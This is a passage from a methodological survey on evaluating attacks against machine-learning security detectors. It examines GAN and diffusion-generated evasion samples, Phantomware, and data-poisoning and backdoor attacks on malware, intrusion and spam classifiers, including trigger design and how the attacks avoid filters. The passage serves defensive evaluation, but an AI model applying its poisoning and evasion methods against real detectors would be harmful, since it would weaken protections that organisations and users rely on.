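A generated feature vector may not correspond to any object that could exist, because the generator's last layer outputs each feature as a separate number. A generator trained on real data learns the usual relationships between features, but only approximately. If the mean packet size differs even slightly from the total bytes divided by the number of packets, no real traffic could produce that vector.

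Even if a generated vector matches an object, that object may be harmless. MalGAN and IDSGAN start from malicious records and label the output malicious without testing whether it still works as an attack. Some generators start from random numbers and receive the label "attack" as an input, so they have no original attack whose function they could preserve. The features also often leave out the harmful part of an attack. For example, a flow record of an attack on a database contains packet counts and byte totals, but not the command that steals the data.

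A generator can also reproduce accidental features of its training data. CICIDS2017, a popular source of training data, contains five weekdays of traffic from 25 simulated users. Suppose every password attack in a recording comes from one program that waits a fixed time between guesses. A generator that imitates the recording well will reproduce that delay, and a detector that relies on the delay will catch the generated attacks. The test then adds no information beyond the original recording, and the detector may still miss an attacker who uses a different program.

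In *mode collapse*, the generator settles on a few patterns. The basic training formula scores samples one at a time, so a generator that has found one convincing pattern can keep repeating it until the discriminator adapts. Hu and Tan gave MalGAN random numbers as input for variety, but its training does not penalise a generator whose output does not depend on them. When they retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, it detected all the changed malware from the test set, about 10,800 vectors if calculated from the paper's proportions. This suggests that the vectors shared an obvious pattern and that thousands of evasions may have been little more than repetitions of one trick, although the paper does not measure their variety.

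Generated samples can also exploit a weakness specific to one detector. In the same experiment, updating the detector once raised its detection rate from almost nothing to 100%. Hu and Tan then retrained MalGAN against the new version, and detection fell to zero within one pass over the data. The same thing happened in each of ten rounds. They conclude that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work under such conditions, because attackers adapt faster than vendors. This might be true, but only for attackers who can both obtain every new version and build a program for any feature vector. To find out whether the samples expose a general weakness, a tester should also try them on detectors that were not used to train the generator.

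### What quality tests measure

Researchers usually support a claim that generated samples are realistic with one or more of these tests:

- Statistical similarity. The tester compares the distribution of each feature, the correlations between features, or the joint distribution of all features.
- Telling real from synthetic. A classifier tries to separate the two. The closer its ROC AUC is to 50%, the better the imitation.
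- Training on synthetic and testing on real data. If the resulting model does about as well as one trained on real data, the samples contain much of the same information.
- Protocol checks. A program looks for values of the wrong type, values outside the permitted range and combinations that the protocol forbids.

*Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, March 2026) applies most of these tests to 11 generators trained on about 170,000 network records. The records have 44 labels, one for normal traffic and 43 for types of attack. To proceed, a generator needed to score at least 65% for similarity and 95% for format. None of the five basic GANs qualified. The four generators that did were CTGAN-2, a GAN that receives the desired label as input; a diffusion model built from decision trees; the small language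 model DistilGPT2; and PATE-CTGAN, a GAN designed to protect the privacy of the training records.

| Test | CTGAN-2 | Diffusion with trees | DistilGPT2 | PATE-CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of features and correlations | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 65.0% |
| Data types and ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Equal means | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Equal covariances | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
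| Equal joint distribution | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| AUC of a random forest telling real from synthetic | 64.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Recall on real data after training on synthetic data | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 3.6% |

For comparison, a random forest trained on real data had a recall of 95.6%. The tests gave conflicting results. PATE-CTGAN passed the tests of means and covariances, but a random forest could separate its records perfectly from real ones, and they were almost useless for training. CTGAN-2 failed the covariance test but was as useful for training as the two generators that passed. Passing one of these tests means only that it found no significant difference. The results also depend on which classifier is used to separate generated records from real ones. For the three better generators, logistic regression was close to guessing, with an AUC of 51% to 54%,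 while the random forest did noticeably better.

Even perfect results would not show that the samples are working attacks. If a program returned randomly chosen training records, its output would have the right distribution, train a model as well as the real data do and pass every protocol check, but it would contain no new attack. Zarkadis and Douligeris found signs of a mild form of this problem in the three better generators, whose records were closer to the training data than to the test data by more than the study's margin for overfitting. Conversely, a working password attack that makes one guess a minute would fail a similarity test if all the recorded attacks were faster.

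Most of these tests also judge the samples as a group, but each attack has to work on its own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated flows are impossible, and a detector classifies 40 flows as benign, all of them among those 50. The group looks realistic, but none of the 40 evasions is a possible attack. This can easily happen, because the detector has never trained on impossible combinations of features. Protocol checks examine each sample, but they accept a correctly formed request that contains no exploit.

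In *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (August 2026), Patel, Garg and Cherukuri described 367,275 real flows of encrypted traffic by seven features, such as duration and packet counts, and generated 734,550 artificial ones. Rather than use a GAN, they grouped the real flows into clusters, drew new values near the cluster centres and adjusted the correlations. They also created some of the normal flows by adding a little noise to real ones. The correlation between any two features stayed within 0.016 of its value in the real data. A tree ensemble trained on the artificial flows classified 93.1% of real flows correctly, compared with 99.8% for one trained on real flows.

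Patel and colleagues present the 93.1% accuracy as about 93% of the original performance, but the error rate rose from 0.2% to 6.9%, or about 35 times as many errors. A bigger problem is that they replaced the attack labels with the output of an anomaly-detection algorithm set to mark 10% of the flows as anomalous. If the test data contain the same share, a program that calls every flow normal is right about 90% of the time. The ensemble also had more trouble with anomalous flows than with normal ones. The 93.1% is therefore almost no evidence of how well generated attacks represent real attacks. It may also be too high. Patel and colleagues mention held-out test data for the models trained on real or mixed flows, but not for the model trained only on artificial flows, so those flows may include near copies of the test flows.

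### Generators that change files or packets

Some of these problems disappear if the generator changes real objects. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, a 2021 review, lists GAN attacks that alter the bytes of program files, including GAPGAN. Features extracted from a real file cannot contradict each other. For network traffic, a generator could choose the padding and delays of real packets. Zolbayar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed only such statistical properties so that they could replay the packets past a detector.

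The tester still has to check that the changed object does harm. Mode collapse and dependence on a single detector also remain possible, because both come from how the generator learns rather than the kind of output it produces.

### NetDiffuser

Diffusion models are a newer alternative to GANs. Training adds noise to real records step by step until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack into this reversal. After each denoising step, a method such as PGD changes selected features to mislead the detector, and the next denoising step moves the record back towards ordinary traffic. The attacker has full access to the detector. An algorithm selects the features that correlate only weakly with the others, for example 16 of the 39 features in the UNSW-NB15 dataset.

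The resulting records are statistically much closer to the original data than those from ordinary gradient attacks. On UNSW-NB15, with a small neural network as the target, one measure of the distance between the two distributions was 0.004, compared with 0.49 for the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). The records were also harder to detect with MANDA, a filter designed to remove adversarial examples before they reach the detector, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Such records are useful for testing these filters, because a filter tested only against FGSM or PGD can appear more effective than it is.

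The reported success rate is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues define it as the relative fall in accuracy after the filter has removed suspicious records.

| Accuracy on UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 89.12% | 89.12% |
| After the attack, without the filter | 16.43% | 65.71% |
| After the attack, with the filter | 62.23% | 46.84% |
| Reported success rate | 30.18% | 47.45% |

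Without the filter, plain FGSM lowers accuracy far more. Under NetDiffuser, the filter lowers accuracy from 65.71% to 46.84% because it removes too many records the detector would have classified correctly, so part of the reported success comes from the filter's error. Accuracy also combines benign and malicious records, so it does not show what share of the malicious flows went undetected.

Weak correlation is also a poor guide to which features an attacker can change independently. Kumar and colleagues give the smallest packet size in each direction as an example of a feature independent of the average packet length. But if both minimums rise to 80 bytes while the average over all packets stays at 60, no flow can match the record. They acknowledge that some dependence remains and consider it weak enough for their purpose. They checked realism with statistical measures and by inspecting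 some samples, but did not build packets.

### Phantomware

Generated samples can improve a detector without being realistic, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet experiment showed for impossible vectors. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, published in October, makes deliberate use of this. The problem is a new malware family of which defenders have only a few files. Phantomware works on *embeddings*, the 128 numbers that a neural malware detector computes from a file before its final decision. It starts from the embedding $g$ of a benign file that is close to the new malware or at the edge of the benign data, and shifts it:

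$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta$$

The direction $\Delta$ points from the benign files towards the few known files of the family and gives more weight to the numbers that best separate the two groups. The distance $\alpha$ is random. The resulting embedding is labelled "malicious" and used only to retrain the detector's last layer. Rullo acknowledges that these embeddings have "no corresponding physical counterpart".

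Rullo tested the detector on real malware, using the ten newest files from each of 57 families. For each family, the detector had trained on five of its files along with all the other families. It caught 510 of the 570 test files. Rullo then retrained it with 50 generated embeddings for each of the 23 families in which it had missed at least one file, and it caught 558.

The false positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The choice of families also favours the method. In the 34 families where the original detector had caught all ten files, retraining could only have matched or worsened the result.

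Rullo also retrained the detector on the output of 11 attacks that modify real program files. Phantomware did better in five of the 23 families, and the results were similar in the rest. Running all the attacks took about 655 minutes per family, even without a sandbox check, while Phantomware took about six. More samples did not always help. For the Vflooder family, five files from one attack raised the number of detected test files from one to all ten, while 49 files from another attack raised it only to four. Rullo attributes the difference to diversity, since the 49 files lay close together in the detector's embedding space.

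### Evidence for three uses

How realistic a generated sample has to be depends on what the tester wants to do with it.

| Use | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training aid | The detector catches more real attacks | Later real attacks that neither the detector nor the generator has seen, and a comparison at the same false positive rate |
| Stress test | The detector makes errors in a certain region | Rules that exclude impossible vectors, several training runs of the generator, and trials on other detectors |
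| Estimate of real risk | A stated attacker gets past the detector at a certain rate | Real objects, a test of their function, the complete detection system and a count of queries |

Generated samples used only to help train a classifier don't have to be possible in practice. A stress test can also include samples that may not work as attacks, provided that the tester treats each evasion as unconfirmed and tries to build a working attack that matches it. Finding no evasions is weak evidence of robustness, because the generator may be producing only a narrow range of patterns that the detector already catches.

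An estimate of real risk has the strictest requirements, because it should count only variants that pass the detector, can be built and still do harm. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious parent samples, a generator makes one variant of each, and 400 variants pass. The testers manage to build 150 of them, and 90 of those still do harm when they run. The attack success rate is then 9%, not 40%. A better generator or a more skilled tester might find working evasions for some of the other 910 parent samples, so 9% is not an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. It is also not the probability that the next real attack will pass, because the mix of generated attacks differs from the mix that real attackers use.

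## Poisoning: what an attacker can place in the training data

An outsider who wants to poison a detector can submit files, send mail or generate traffic. Unlike a developer who retrains the detector on generated samples, the outsider usually can't choose which samples enter the training set or how they are labeled. Anyone testing a poisoning attack therefore has to explain how each poisoned sample would get into the training set, as well as what it does to the model.

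### The route into the training set

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) describes how outsiders' files usually get into a malware detector's training data. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and many get them from platforms where anyone can submit a file for scanning. The platform runs several antivirus engines on each file and derives a label from their results. The company trains its model on these files and may add a smaller set that its own staff have checked. Because software changes, it has to collect new files and retrain regularly.

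| Stage | What happens to a file | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone uploads it, and the company obtains it | The file and the number of uploads, but not what the company takes |
| Labelling | Antivirus engines scan it | The label, but only through the file's content |
| Deduplication and filtering | The company removes copies, damaged files and outliers | How much the files differ from one another |
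| Selection | The company draws a sample or picks files for analysts | Little, beyond guessing which files it prefers |
| Feature mapping | A program turns the file into a vector | The features the attacker knows and can set |
| Retraining | The company trains, checks and releases a new model | Nothing |

In active learning, the current model picks the samples for which a human label would help most, so selection can also expose an attacker's samples to human inspection. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies poisoning of image classifiers through this step. The attacker cannot change labels, and the poisoned samples must go unnoticed by the people who inspect them.

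### Three kinds of poisoning

An *availability* attack makes the model worse in general. A *targeted* attack makes it misclassify one chosen object or a narrow group of objects. A *backdoor* attack teaches the model to associate a *trigger*, a particular combination of feature values, with the class the attacker wants. The model then classifies malware that carries the trigger as benign, and classifies everything else as before.

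Each kind of poisoning needs different evidence. A drop in overall accuracy demonstrates an availability attack, but a backdoor can be fully effective without changing accuracy.

### Control of the object and control of its label

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes two forms of backdoor attack. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker puts the trigger into samples from another class and relabels them as the target class. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker puts the trigger into samples that already belong to the target class.

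Clean-label poisoning is harder for the attacker. If malware with a trigger is labeled "benign", little else in the file explains that label, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. A calculator program with the same trigger has other features that indicate it is benign, so the model is much less likely to learn to rely on the trigger. But anyone who inspects the data is less likely to notice the calculator, because its label is correct.

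An attacker who submits files to a scanning platform is normally limited to clean-label poisoning. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) assumes an attacker on intrusion detectors who can both insert the trigger and flip the label. It suggests that the attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site where the victim finds it, or infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data. Both are possible, but a result for this attacker does not apply to one who can only send traffic.

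### The feasible set for poisoning

For evasion, the changed object has to meet the semantic constraints described earlier. A poisoned object also has to get through the pipeline, so the feasible set contains only objects that meet five conditions:

1. The object exists, and the attacker can make it.
2. The defender collects it.
3. It receives the label the attack needs from a process the attacker does not run.
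4. It survives deduplication, filtering and selection.
5. The trigger, or whatever else should affect the model, is still present in the feature vector.

The last condition can fail even if the file reaches the training set intact. If the trigger is a function name that hashes to the same position as several common names, the model cannot distinguish it from them. If a company drops a feature in its next version, any trigger that depends on that feature stops working.

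Experiments that edit the training table directly skip most of these steps. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) overwrite feature values in benign rows already in the training set. They keep the labels and restrict the trigger to features an attacker could plausibly edit, but build no files. A real attacker cannot edit a row the company has already collected, so they have to submit a new file, which the company may never use.

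*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich et al., 2026) reports effective backdoors after poisoning 0.001% of the training data. The best triggers were timing features, such as the total of all gaps between packets in one direction. But changing only the total makes it inconsistent with the average gap in the same record. To change the total in real traffic, an attacker would have to send packets more slowly, which also changes the average and usually the duration. For packets that come back from a server, the attacker would also need some control over the server. The experiment shows that the classifier learns such a trigger easily, but 0.001% is not an estimate of how much traffic an attacker would need.

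*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) works with raw packets instead. The attacker cannot access the program that computes the features, must follow the network protocol and contributes only benign traffic. The attack succeeded with 1% or less of the training data poisoned, so a trigger can survive feature extraction that the attacker cannot inspect. The attack still depends on the defender recording this traffic and training on it as benign.

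Assuming unrealistic attacker access can be useful if the paper explains the assumption's purpose. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, calls this generally unrealistic and presents the result as a worst case.

### Turning a percentage into effort

Suppose an attacker needs a share $p$ of a training set of $N$ files, submits $r$ files a day, and a fraction $a$ of them ends up in the training set with the right label. The attack then takes

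$$\text{days} = \frac{pN}{ra}$$

To poison 0.5% of a training set of 600,000 files, an attacker must get 3,000 files accepted. At 100 submissions a day and 30% acceptance, 30 files a day get through, so the attacker needs 100 days and 10,000 submissions. The acceptance rate would be about 30% if, for example, 99% of the files kept their label, the company collected half of those, and 60% of the collected files survived filtering and selection.

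| Training files | Poisoned share | Accepted files needed | Time at 30 accepted files a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 4 days |
| 600,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 | 100 days |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 500,000 | 46 years |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 | 34 days |

Reaching the same 0.5% share can therefore take the attacker 100 days or 46 years, depending on the size of the training set. It matters whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of files, which a tester can find out by repeating the experiment with training sets of several sizes. If the company trains only on files from the past 60 days, this attacker never has more than 1,800 files in the training set and cannot reach 3,000 by waiting.

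### The spam filter

The 2008 spam-filter attack mentioned at the start had an unusually easy way into the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, assuming that an organisation retrains it periodically, for instance every week, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker writes the body of each message but not its header, and every attack message is labelled "spam". The attack needs that label, so the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into mislabelling the messages.

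SpamBayes gives each word a raw spam score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "contract" occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, so the filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.68. The filter smooths such scores and combines the most informative ones, so a message full of affected words now looks like spam.

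In the *dictionary attack*, each message contains a huge list of words. Adding 101 such messages (about 1%) to a training set of 10,000 caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the list contained 90,000 words from online discussion groups.

The 1% is a share of messages, but the filter learns from words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages contained six to seven times as many words as the entire original training set. By that ratio, an attack message was over 300 times as long as an average original one, and the 101 messages that made up the 1% supplied about three quarters of all the words. A limit on message length could have stopped this version of the attack.

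The *focused attack* tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam that contains words likely to appear in the bid. In a test with 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages, the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in each target. This changed the classification of 60% of the targets. The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

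Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if including it causes too many errors. In a preliminary test, this defence caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the focused attack, because that attack harms the filtering of a future message, which was not among the messages used for the check.

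### A backdoor in Windows malware detectors

Severi and colleagues attacked two models trained on the 600,000 labelled files of the first EMBER dataset. They found influential features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's score, and then chose values for those features. Two strategies favoured rare values or values with little influence towards either class. A third, the *combined* strategy, picked values that already occur together in benign files.

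When the attacker could choose features freely, placing an eight-feature trigger in 3,000 benign training files, 0.5% of the total, cut the tree ensemble's detection rate for malware carrying the trigger to 10%. With 6,000 files, the rate fell below 3%.

They then asked which features a program could change in real Windows files. Of the 2,351 features, all but 35 came from hashing and were very hard to set to a chosen value. Many of the 35 depended on one another, and removing the conflicting ones left 17. The table compares triggers of similar size on the tree ensemble, each with 6,000 poisoned samples. The filter is Isolation Forest, which removes records that are easy to separate from the rest.

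| Trigger values | Triggered malware detected, 16 features chosen freely | Detected, 17 editable features | Poisoned samples removed by the filter | Detected after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.2% | 59.4% | 6,000 | 99.2% |
| Little influence | 0.02% | 55.8% | 6,000 | 99.2% |
| Combined | 0.06% | 83.2% | 204 | 83.7% |

The paper calls the attack restricted to editable features slightly less effective than the unrestricted one, which is hard to reconcile with this table. The paper also reports 44.6% detection for an attacker with less knowledge of the model, so other runs may have been stronger. The restricted attack was about as effective with 2% of the data poisoned as the unrestricted attack was with 1%. At 30 accepted files a day, poisoning 2% would take 400 days instead of 200.

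The filter removed every sample with the more effective triggers, along with more than 11,000 clean benign files. It missed nearly all the combined triggers, but those got only about one malware file in six past the detector. The filter also worked only when it was restricted to the 32 most important features, and it found about 1% of the poisoned samples when applied to all features.

Severi and colleagues also put the triggers into real files and ran them in a sandbox. The trigger for the tree ensemble could be added to 75 of 100 benign programs, and all 75 kept their benign label. Of 100 malware files, 93 showed malicious behaviour before the change, but only 47 did with the trigger added. Most failures occurred because a file was already larger than the size the trigger required. An attacker who writes new malware can plan for this, but for existing malware the success rate has to count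 the files that broke as failures.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, published at a security conference in 2023, start from the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. Their trigger should work only together with features typical of the author's own family. They search for a set of features $m$ to switch on by minimising

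$$\lambda_1 \ell_T + \lambda_2 \ell_R + \lambda_3 \ell_B + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is large if the author's malware still causes an alarm when it carries the trigger. The second is large if other malware with the trigger passes undetected, and the third is large if benign apps with the trigger cause an alarm. The last term keeps the trigger small. Because the best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, the program alternates between updating the trigger and updating a local copy of the model.

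The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. As in the earlier Android experiment, an app counted as benign only if no antivirus engine flagged it, so a single flag would keep a poisoned benign app out of the training set. The default poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 benign apps.

Yang and colleagues first set features directly. They then built triggers from working code taken from benign apps, partly to avoid changing the label. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Some of this code also added other features as a side effect, which made the trigger larger.

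| Malware family to protect | Its apps that pass, features set directly | Its apps that pass, trigger from real code | Other malware that passes, real code | Trigger features, direct and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 92.5% | 13.3% | 20 and 31 |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% | 18 and 6 |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 92.0% | 41.8% | 23 and 53 |

Using real code lowered the attack's success rate by 3 to 14 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in the Windows experiment. The F1 score on clean apps was 0.926 both before and after poisoning. A method that inspects trained models for backdoors had an AUC of 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor, but only 0.51 to 0.52 against these backdoors, which is close to guessing.

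These results are for an attacker who has the full training data and a local model of the same design. When the attacker had only 10% of the data and set features directly, success remained at 95% for Mobisec but fell to 49% for Tencentprotect. Mobisec had only 48 apps, so a few can noticeably change its rate.

### Labels and filters in newer studies

The main weakness of clean-label attacks is that the model can learn the benign label from a file's content instead of from the trigger. To address this, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, alter benign Windows programs so that the current detector rates them as suspicious, then add the trigger. The content is then weaker evidence for the benign label, so the model learns more from the trigger. With 320 poisoned files among 32,000, the share of triggered malware that passed one neural network rose from 5% to between 65% and 73%, depending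 on how they altered the files. For a second network it rose only from 10% to 14%, so testing a single network would have been misleading.

The attack needs the detector's numerical scores. Its search evaluates about 1,000 versions of each program, or 320,000 for the 320 files. An outsider could hardly do this on a company's own system without being noticed. Xin and colleagues checked that samples of the altered files still had a valid structure but did not run them.

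They also tested whether the files would keep their label by scanning 100 poisoned programs for each way of altering them. Only 1% reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for the label "malicious", compared with 97% when the alterations started from pieces of malware. EMBER2024 labels a file benign only if it has no detections, so a file can avoid the malicious label without getting the benign one. The successful files had about 0.5 detections on average, so nearly half could have had at least one and dropped out of the training set.

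Utomo and colleagues show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the dataset and on which benign samples carry the trigger. With 1% poisoning and randomly chosen benign samples, a trigger of rare values got 78% of malware past the detector on EMBER 2018 but only 16% on the 64-bit Windows files of EMBER2024. When the poisoned samples were benign files that resemble malware, these rates rose to 98% and 99% respectively, but Isolation Forest found all of the poisoned samples. A trigger made of values that occur together got 79% and 99% of malware past the detector, and Isolation Forest found only 1% and 10% of its poisoned samples. The trade-off between an effective trigger and an inconspicuous one may therefore be weaker than the 2020 results suggested, though nobody has yet put these triggers into actual files.

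### Does realism matter if a tiny share is enough?

For some pipelines, if poisoning 0.1% or even 0.001% of the data is enough, it doesn't matter how hard each sample is to place. Anyone can send 101 emails, and a person who publishes a poisoned dataset controls every row of it. Even if only 1% of submissions were accepted, an attacker who submitted 100 apps a day could place the 100 apps in the *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiment in 100 days.

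But extra submissions help only if some of them can get through. The infected office computer from earlier sections cannot add any flows to the training data if the vendor trains the detector on its own recordings, however few the attack needs. An attack that depends on malware with a benign label fails if the antivirus engines recognise the malware. Submissions also don't fail independently. All poisoned files share a trigger, so a filter that recognises one can remove them all, as happened to the 6,000 files with rare values. Sending twice as many would only have made the group easier to find.

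The small shares of poisoned data come from experiments in which every poisoned sample arrived with the right label, so they measure how much damage a successful delivery could do. To estimate the chance of delivery, a tester can send harmless marked files through a copy of the real pipeline and count how many reach the training set.

### What a poisoning report must state

- **Share and count.** The report gives the number of poisoned objects, their share of the whole training set and of their class, and the number of submissions needed to place them. For text, the share of words matters as well.
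- **Label control.** It says who assigns the labels, by what exact rule, and how many poisoned objects received the label they needed.
- **Retraining schedule.** It says how often the defender retrains, whether training starts afresh or adjusts the old model, and how long old data stay in the set.
- **Filters.** It lists the checks, counts the poisoned and clean objects each one removed, and gives the attack's success after retraining on what remained.
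- **Clean accuracy.** It compares detection and false positive rates on unmodified objects with those of models retrained without poison, over several runs.
- **Success on unseen triggered objects.** The test uses malware that played no part in training or in the search for the trigger, and counts only files that still work. It also runs the same files through a clean model, because a trigger can cause evasion without any poisoning. Spelter and colleagues found that clean flow detectors are often very sensitive to changes in a single feature. If 40% of triggered files pass the poisoned model and 15% pass the clean one, poisoning accounts for 25 percentage points.

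## Checking diversity and leakage in a robustness test

A test can use working attacks and a realistic attacker model and still give a misleading success rate. The attacks may be so alike that they amount to a handful of cases. The developers may also have built the detector with information about the test that they would not have in practice.

### Four levels of diversity

Attack samples can differ from one another at four levels.

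| Level | What varies | Risk if it varies too little |
|---|---|---|
| Parent samples | The original malicious objects | A few parents happen to be easy or hard to disguise |
| Malware families or attack types | For example, ransomware and password stealers, or floods and password guessing | The result holds for one kind of attack only |
| Transformations | The kinds of edit, such as adding code, padding packets or slowing them down | The detector resists one edit and fails on another |
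| Search methods | The way the attack chooses edits, such as gradients, queries or random trials | A weak search makes the detector look robust |

The number of variants is a poor measure of diversity, because software can make thousands from one file by changing a few bytes of padding. A generator can also produce many variants that repeat a few patterns, which is called mode collapse. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) presents 44,347 adversarial Windows programs labelled by family and 33,596 labelled by type, with evasion rates against the EMBER classifier of 98.35% and 92.20% respectively. If all 44,347 programs were independent, the margin of error on the first rate would be about 0.1 percentage points. But programs made from the same parent or by the same generator often evade detection for the same reason, so the true margin could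 be larger, and it would still apply only to EMBER.

An unbalanced mix of families can distort the overall success rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 variants come from one family and 98% of them pass, while four other families have 25 variants each and 20% of each family's variants pass. The overall success rate is 90%, but the average of the five families' rates is 36%. A report should give the rate for each family and a count for each level, such as "1,000 variants of 20 parents from five families, made with three kinds of edit and one search method".

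### Effective sample size

Statisticians who survey several members of each household face a similar problem, since people who live together tend to give similar answers. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For $n$ variants, with $m$ from each parent, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The *within-parent correlation* $\rho$ measures how much more alike the results are for two variants of one parent than for two variants of different parents. At 0 they are no more alike, and at 1 each parent's variants either all pass or all fail. If 90% of variants pass and $\rho$ is 0.8, a variant has a 98% chance of passing when another variant of the same parent passes, but only an 18% chance when that other variant fails.

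With a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 variants from 20 parents (50 per parent) have an effective sample size of $1000 / (1 + 49 \times 0.8)$, or about 25. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a 90% success rate under different designs, all with the same correlation.

| Parents | Variants of each | Total variants | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 points |
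| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 12 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 25 | 12 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 238 | 4 points |

Making ten times as many variants of the same 20 parents barely reduces the margin of error, because the effective sample size can never exceed $20/0.8 = 25$. Spreading the original 1,000 variants over 200 parents cuts the margin to about a third of its original size.

The margins use a normal approximation, which is rough for so small a sample. For example, adding 12 points to 90% gives 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from about 72% to 97%. This interval is also approximate, because the tester has to estimate the correlation from the same 20 parents. When each parent has the same number of variants, the tester can use a simpler method: calculate the share of variants that pass for each parent and treat the 20 shares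 as the data. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{20}$ is the standard error of the overall rate.

The tester should also state whether the success rate is per variant or per parent, because an attacker may need only one variant that works. If at least one of each parent's 50 variants works, the success rate per parent is 100%, even if most variants fail. That rate applies only if the attacker can find out which variant works, so the query budget should include the queries needed to do so.

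### Measuring how different the attacks are

Counts do not show whether two parents or two edits lead to nearly the same feature vector. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, proposed three measures of spread, calculated only for the samples that pass:

- *Deviation* is the standard deviation of the samples around their mean.
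- *Nearest-neighbour distance* is the average distance from a sample to its closest neighbours. They used five neighbours.
- *Spanning-tree distance* is the average length of a link in the shortest network that connects all the samples.

An invented example with a single feature and six samples in each set shows why one measure is not enough. It uses one nearest neighbour instead of five.

| Values of the six samples | Deviation | Nearest-neighbour distance | Spanning-tree distance |
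|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 9.8, 9.9, 10 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second set has the largest deviation even though it contains only two patterns. Its nearest-neighbour distance shows the repetition, but the spanning-tree distance is needed to distinguish this set from the third, which contains a single pattern.

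Sethi and Kantardzic used these measures in a probing framework called Seed-Explore-Exploit. The attacker obtains a legitimate example, sends up to 1,000 probes to learn what the detector accepts, and then generates 2,000 attack samples. In the *anchor points* version, the attacker stays close to accepted probes. In the *reverse engineering* version, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the probes and uses it to check candidates farther away. Against linear detectors on ten datasets, three of them from security, an average of 97.7% of the anchor points samples passed, compared with 91.2% of the reverse engineering samples. The reverse engineering samples were more diverse by all three measures.

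This diversity mattered when the defender began to block known attacks. In a simulation, the defender stored the 2,000 attack samples and rejected anything close enough to one of them, and the attacker then sent 2,000 more. The filter stopped 45% of the new anchor points samples on average, but none of the reverse engineering samples on eight of the ten datasets. A tester who compared only the initial success rates would have wrongly judged the anchor points attack more dangerous.

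These results are old, and the attacks were feature vectors built outward from legitimate examples, which nobody checked for harmful behavior. Distance measures can also give high diversity scores to impossible vectors in regions with little data, because those vectors lie far from everything else. Testers should therefore calculate these measures only for working evasions, with the same feature scaling and the same number of samples in each set. The published spanning-tree values also seem to be divided by all 2,000 samples, including those that failed, so they fall when the success rate falls.

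A later tool from Bostani and colleagues compares two attacks by counting how often each one alters each feature and plotting the two sets of counts against each other. They used it to compare a training attack with a test attack, but it can also show whether two search methods with different names exploit the same features.

### Forms of leakage

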